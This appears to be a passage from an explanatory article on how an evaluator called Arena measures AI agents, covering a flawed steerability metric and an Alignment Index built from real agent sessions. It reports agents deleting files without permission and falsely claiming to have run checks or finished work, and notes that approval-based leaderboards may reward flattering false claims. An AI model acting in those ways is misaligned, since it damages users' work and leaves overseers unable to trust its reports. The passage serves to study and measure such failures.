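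Measures of success can also accidentally reward the wrong behavior. Steerability originally counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine scored 90%, while one that made one mistake and didn't fix it scored zero. The bash signal gave no credit to models that never made an error. Arena corrected these flaws in September and October 2026, and revised the signals again in November. It published each change, which lets outsiders see when a model's rank moved because the measurement changed.

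The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, measures behaviour that a satisfied user might miss. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and tracks three failures: acting without permission, attributing things falsely, and claiming to have completed work they did not do. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

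Like flattery, a false claim of completion tells people what they would like to hear. A leaderboard based on approval may reward such a claim, while the index counts it as a failure. But the index does not measure undeserved praise, excessive length or unnecessary headings, so an agent could do well on it and still do all three. It also covers agents that work in files and programs. When someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, no session log shows whether the answer was honest.
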